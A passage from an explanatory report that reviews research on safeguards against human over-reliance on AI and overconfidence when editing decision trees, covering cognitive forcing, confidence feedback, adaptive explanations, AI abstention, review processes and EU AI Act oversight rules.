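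Forcing also failed to improve results overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point gain on those meals should have raised the overall score by nearly 5 points, but it rose by only 1. The averages imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to about 67%. This rough estimate, which Buçinca and colleagues did not test, suggests that forcing made people miss some of the AI's good suggestions, perhaps because some people never clicked to see them.

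The forcing designs hurt user ratings less than the paper's abstract suggests. People rated their complexity at 2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 for the ordinary designs. Ratings of trust, difficulty and willingness to use the system did not differ reliably. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, did worse when it was wrong. That could happen with any design, because people who trust an AI are more likely to accept its mistakes.

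Forcing may help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of full answers that were right rose from 2% to 11% among participants who enjoy mental effort. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier measure, picking the right ingredient.

Later studies give mixed results. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six kinds of support on 108 people, 18 for each kind, who answered questions about planning meals for diabetes. They answered each question alone, saw the AI's answer, and then received the support. Asking people to enter their own confidence did not significantly improve accuracy, nor did asking them questions about the AI's suggestion. According to the abstract, both may have lowered accuracy. The groups were small, and these steps may have come too late to change people's minds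 because they had already seen the AI's answer. Accuracy improved among people who saw the AI's confidence beside their own, which takes little effort to read. The paper gives contradictory accounts of whether visual explanations helped.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested two ten-second delays with people answering science questions. When trust was high, a pause between seeing the AI's answer and making a final choice reduced reliance errors and improved accuracy. When trust was low, a message that the AI was thinking, shown before its answer appeared, did not help. This fits the idea that a pause works by giving people time to examine a suggestion rather than by making the AI seem more careful.

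An editing tool could easily add a pause before the user accepts a new tree. Ten seconds is enough to notice that the cut-off has moved from 130 to 138, but not to find out what happened to the patients between those values. A pause would therefore work best with a list of those patients. Without the list, users who are already sure of 130 could use the pause to think of reasons to keep it.

### Who goes first

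One of Buçinca and colleagues' three forcing designs had people choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, and it did no better or worse than the other two. Who goes first may matter more in editing, because the first draft stays in the tree while the other party works on it.

Suppose the user alone would choose a cut-off of 130, the AI alone would choose 145, and whoever goes second moves the existing value only a third of the way toward their own choice. If the user goes first, the cut-off ends at 135, and if the AI goes first, it ends at 140. The result stays closer to the first choice, so if that choice was the worse one, more of its error remains than in the reverse order. CoExplain's enhancements follow the user-first order, and a high similarity setting makes the AI move the cut-off even less.

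The user and the AI could instead draft separate trees and then compare them. The user would know to look at exactly the patients between 130 and 145, and neither value would have influenced the other. This takes longer, and users who have committed to a value may defend it.

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected people's views on explanations in both orders. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI that showed which words had influenced its verdict. In the first experiment, with 118 people, some participants chose the words they thought relevant, and others criticised the words the AI had chosen. A second model learned each person's preferences from a small sample and then prioritised matching words in later explanations. In the second experiment, 161 people saw explanations that reflected the preferences of a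 panel of similar users.

Lai and colleagues found evidence that these selective explanations reduced over-reliance and improved decisions. Participants also felt they understood the model better. When they gave their own input, they found the AI more useful but had a higher workload. Lai and colleagues attribute some of the benefits to the chance to give input.

The input changed what the AI displayed but not how it made its predictions. This is a risk for overconfident users, because an explanation can play down reasons they disagree with even though the model still uses them. If the clinic user thought cholesterol was irrelevant, a selective display might make it less prominent while it continued to affect the ratings. Users' preferences were a good guide in this task because most people know which words make a review positive, but they would be a poorer guide to heart disease.

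### Correcting self-confidence

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to bring people's confidence into line with their accuracy. In an experiment without AI, 241 people predicted other people's incomes and stated how sure they were. Before rating their confidence, one group named features that might make their answer wrong, and another bet up to ten coins on their answer. A third group first made 20 extra predictions with feedback on whether their confidence had matched the result, then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy. A control group had no such help.

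Considering the opposite and receiving feedback both reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy, but betting had no reliable effect. All three groups predicted more accurately than the control group. The control group had the worst calibration, yet its members were more satisfied that their confidence was appropriate than people who considered the opposite or received feedback, so users may not notice that they need this kind of help. Considering the opposite also felt more complex and demanding than the other methods.

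Ma and colleagues then tested the feedback with 117 people who had an AI's help. The feedback improved calibration and performance and reduced under-reliance, but did not reduce over-reliance. If the same is true of editing, feedback could help a user who is so sure of 130 that they reject good suggestions, but not one who accepts 138 without checking. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the feedback group made 20 extra predictions and learned the right answers.

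The feedback could also mislead people who are already well calibrated. Ma and colleagues count a prediction as overconfident if the person was highly confident and wrong. Suppose someone makes 20 predictions with 80% confidence and gets 16 right. Their calibration is perfect, but if 80% counts as high confidence, the feedback labels four predictions overconfident and none underconfident. The chart would show no problem, but someone who focused more on the labels might become too unsure. After the tutorial that He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tested, people who had underestimated themselves used advice less well, although this may be due to chance.

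For editing, the feedback would have to cover rules. Before saving 130, a user could estimate how many of the next 100 patients whose ratings change will be rated correctly. If the estimate was 80 and the records later showed 40, the user would learn that they had overestimated the rule, which feedback on single patients cannot teach. None of these experiments tried this.

Another proposal is to deliberately raise or lower people's self-confidence. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues estimated what this could achieve in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025). They asked 121 people to read short summaries of company calls with analysts and predict whether share prices would rise or fall, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The table shows how often people accepted the AI's prediction when it differed from their own.

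| | High self-confidence | Low self-confidence | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 27.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% more acceptance when confidence is low |
| AI wrong | 20.9% | 43.2% | 51.6% less acceptance when confidence is high |

The 47.6% and 51.6% that the paper presents as potential gains in team performance are relative changes in acceptance rates. The absolute differences are 13.3 and 22.3 percentage points. These figures come from comparing decisions people felt more sure about with decisions they felt less sure about. Takayanagi and colleagues did not change anyone's confidence, and they call the assumption of perfect control over it unrealistic.

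Achieving both gains would also require knowing in advance whether the AI is right, to lower people's confidence when the AI is right and raise it when it's wrong. A system that knew this could correct the AI's prediction instead. Lowering everyone's confidence would increase acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance of right advice. If the rates in the table held, it would help only when the AI was right in more than about 63% of disagreements.

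Takayanagi and colleagues could predict whether a person's confidence was high or low with about 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They suggest changing the emotional tone of a text to influence confidence, but tone and confidence had a correlation of only 0.221. A more positive summary could also make readers expect the price to rise, regardless of the facts.

### Adapting the AI to the user

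Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors made opposite errors at high and low trust. They also tested an AI that adjusted its explanations to users' trust. After each question, participants rated their trust from 0 to 10. When trust was below 5, the AI added reasons in favour of its next answer. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why its answer might be wrong.

In one test with 30 people per group, participants answered science questions with help from the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B. Adapting the explanations reduced rejection of correct advice from 65.1% to 44.4% when trust was low, and acceptance of wrong advice from 56.4% to 42.4% when trust was high. Accuracy across these low-trust and high-trust moments rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. Doctors who used a simulated AI to diagnose patients also benefited from both kinds of explanation.

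Always showing supporting explanations worked less well. It lowered the doctors' accuracy, and on science questions with a well-calibrated AI, it increased under-reliance when trust was low. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people had seen so many misleading explanations that they stopped believing them.

The method depends on knowing how much the user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to estimate trust from the record of earlier answers, and none scored above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, at detecting either high or low trust. If a tool misclassified low trust as high, it would give reasons against a suggestion to someone already inclined to reject it. Srinivasan and Thomason also note that high trust can be justified when the AI is much more accurate than the user. Reasons for doubt could then cause under-reliance.

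An editing tool cannot hide its explanation from users who trust it too much, because the explanation is what they edit. It could adapt only the comments beside each suggestion. For example, it could show a user who has accepted the last ten changes a reason to doubt the suggested value of 138.

An AI can also abstain from giving advice on some decisions. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied 455 people who each made eight personal-finance decisions. For roughly half of them, the AI gave no advice on two decisions chosen at random from the third through the sixth. The others received advice on all eight. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, which the study used to measure how abstention affected later acceptance.

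| Advice accepted on the last two decisions | AI always advises | AI sometimes abstains |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own expertise highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Acceptance rose by 15.1 points among the self-rated experts and fell by 5.3 points among the others. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, but the fall alone was not. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention, so their belief in their expertise seems to have mattered more than their skill.

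Among self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance. Acceptance began at similar levels, 60.6% with abstention and 56.7% without. Later, it was 67.2% among those whose AI had sometimes abstained and 41.4% among those who had always received advice. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice, which the self-rated experts found less burdensome when the AI sometimes abstained. But they estimate that the lower burden raised acceptance by only about 2.3 points, so it doesn't explain most of the 15.1-point rise.

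The comparison group may have made abstention look better than it is. When the AI would have abstained, it instead told participants in this group to switch to a particular good option, even if they had already chosen another good one. Self-rated experts may have found this pointless. Wolczynski and colleagues found no link between the number of such disagreements and later acceptance, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

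The experiment used only correct advice, so it cannot show whether abstention also makes people accept more wrong advice. In practice, an AI would probably abstain when unsure, which should make its remaining advice more accurate. But users of an editing tool could mistake silence for approval. If the AI leaves 130 alone because it has too few records to judge it, a user may conclude that the AI agrees with that number. A note saying that the AI has too little data on these patients would avoid this.

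### Showing writers what they took from the AI

When an explanation is written as prose, users can lose track of which ideas came from the AI. Welzel and Vincent built a writing tool that continuously shows how closely the user's text resembles the AI's suggestion. They tried it with only four students, who thought aloud while writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice. The students seemed to become more aware of how they were using the AI's text, but Welzel and Vincent had no comparison group and did not test whether the students caught more mistakes.

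A similarity score does not distinguish good borrowing from bad. A writer could lower it by rewording a false claim or by deleting a true one. On a decision tree, changing the AI's cut-off from 138 to 139 would make it count as the user's own but affect the ratings of very few patients. Marking each test with its origin would be more useful, because users could then see which ones they had never considered for themselves.

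### Review by other people

An organisation can also check edits after a user makes them, by keeping a history of edits, restoring an earlier version, testing edits on records that played no part in writing them, or asking a second person to approve them. The experiments described so far did not test whether any of these measures reduces overconfidence or over-reliance among editors, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning.

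A useful log records each change, who proposed it and why, and what data they had. Without one, for example, C15 could easily have taken credit for accuracy gains in the income task that came from the AI's edits. But a log that names an expert as the source of a rule could make others reluctant to question it.

Rollback, which restores an earlier version, limits the damage from a bad edit but does not undo the decisions already made. If an edit changes 300 ratings a year and the clinic reverses it after four months, it has already affected about 100 patients. Reversing only one change can also create a tree that nobody intended. Suppose the cut-off was lowered from 150 to 130 and locked, and the AI raised the age limit from 50 to 56 to compensate. If the clinic restores the cut-off to 150 but keeps the age limit at 56, patients aged 51 to 56 with very high readings still get a low rating.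 Restoring the whole earlier tree avoids this, but also removes any good edits made since.

Testing on held-out records has the most evidence behind it. In the experiment by Wu, Weld and Heer, only a test on separate reviews showed that the gains people saw on screen did not carry over. The test needs enough cases that the edit affects. If an edit changes 12% of ratings and only 37.5% of the new ratings are right, it changes about 24 ratings in 200 held-out records, and there is a 7% chance that most of them are right, making the edit look good. With 1,000 records, that chance is well below 1%.

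Repeated use weakens the test. If users try ten bad edits on the same 200 records, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass by luck. Testing on records from the same hospital can also make a good edit look bad, such as the radiologist's instruction to ignore the portable scanner's mark.

Adding a second reviewer also stops more bad edits but blocks more good ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 proposed edits are good, and that each reviewer rejects 60% of bad edits and 10% of good ones. One reviewer lets through 72 good edits and 8 bad ones. If a second, independent reviewer must also approve each edit, about 65 good edits and 3 bad ones remain, so the second reviewer stops about 5 more bad edits and 7 more good ones. This is worthwhile only if a bad edit does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a good edit does good.

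Reviewers also need to work independently. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and agrees without checking half the time, the second reviewer stops only half as many bad edits as they would working alone. The clinic could give each reviewer the list of affected patients and ask for a decision before showing them anyone else's.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses people's over-reliance on AI but not their overconfidence in their own judgment. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it.

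Article 14 does require a form of second review for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

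### The safeguards compared

The evidence in this table comes from advice or writing studies unless it says otherwise.

| Safeguard | Target | Evidence | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Over-reliance | Buçinca and colleagues: fewer wrong ingredients accepted, no overall gain | Under-reliance; a more complex tool |
| User works first | Over-reliance | One of the forcing designs above, no better than the others | The user's early mistakes stay in the tree |
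| AI works first | Overconfidence | No direct test of the order in editing | The AI's early mistakes stay in the tree |
| Explanations selected using people's input | Over-reliance | Lai and colleagues: less over-reliance and better decisions | Overconfidence, if the display plays down reasons the user rejects |
| Feedback on confidence | Overconfidence and underconfidence | Ma and colleagues: less under-reliance, no fall in over-reliance | Well-calibrated people may become too unsure |
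| Pushing confidence up or down | Both reliance errors | Takayanagi and colleagues: a projection, with no intervention tested | Either error, if the push is in the wrong direction |
| Explanations adapted to trust | Both reliance errors | Srinivasan and Thomason: both fell when people reported their trust | Either error, if the tool misjudges trust |
| Abstention | Under-reliance among self-rated experts | Wolczynski and colleagues: acceptance up 15.1 points among self-rated experts, with only correct advice | Less acceptance among others; silence mistaken for approval |
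| Display of similarity to the AI's text | Over-reliance | Welzel and Vincent: a trial with four people | Rewording of false claims; deletion of true ones |
| Edit history and rollback | Both failures | No test as a safeguard | Deference to named experts; loss of good edits |
| Held-out tests | Both failures | Wu, Weld and Heer: a separate test showed that on-screen gains did not carry over | Rejection of good edits when the test data share the model's fault |
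| Second reviewer | Both failures | No test in editing | Rejection of good edits; deference to the first reviewer |
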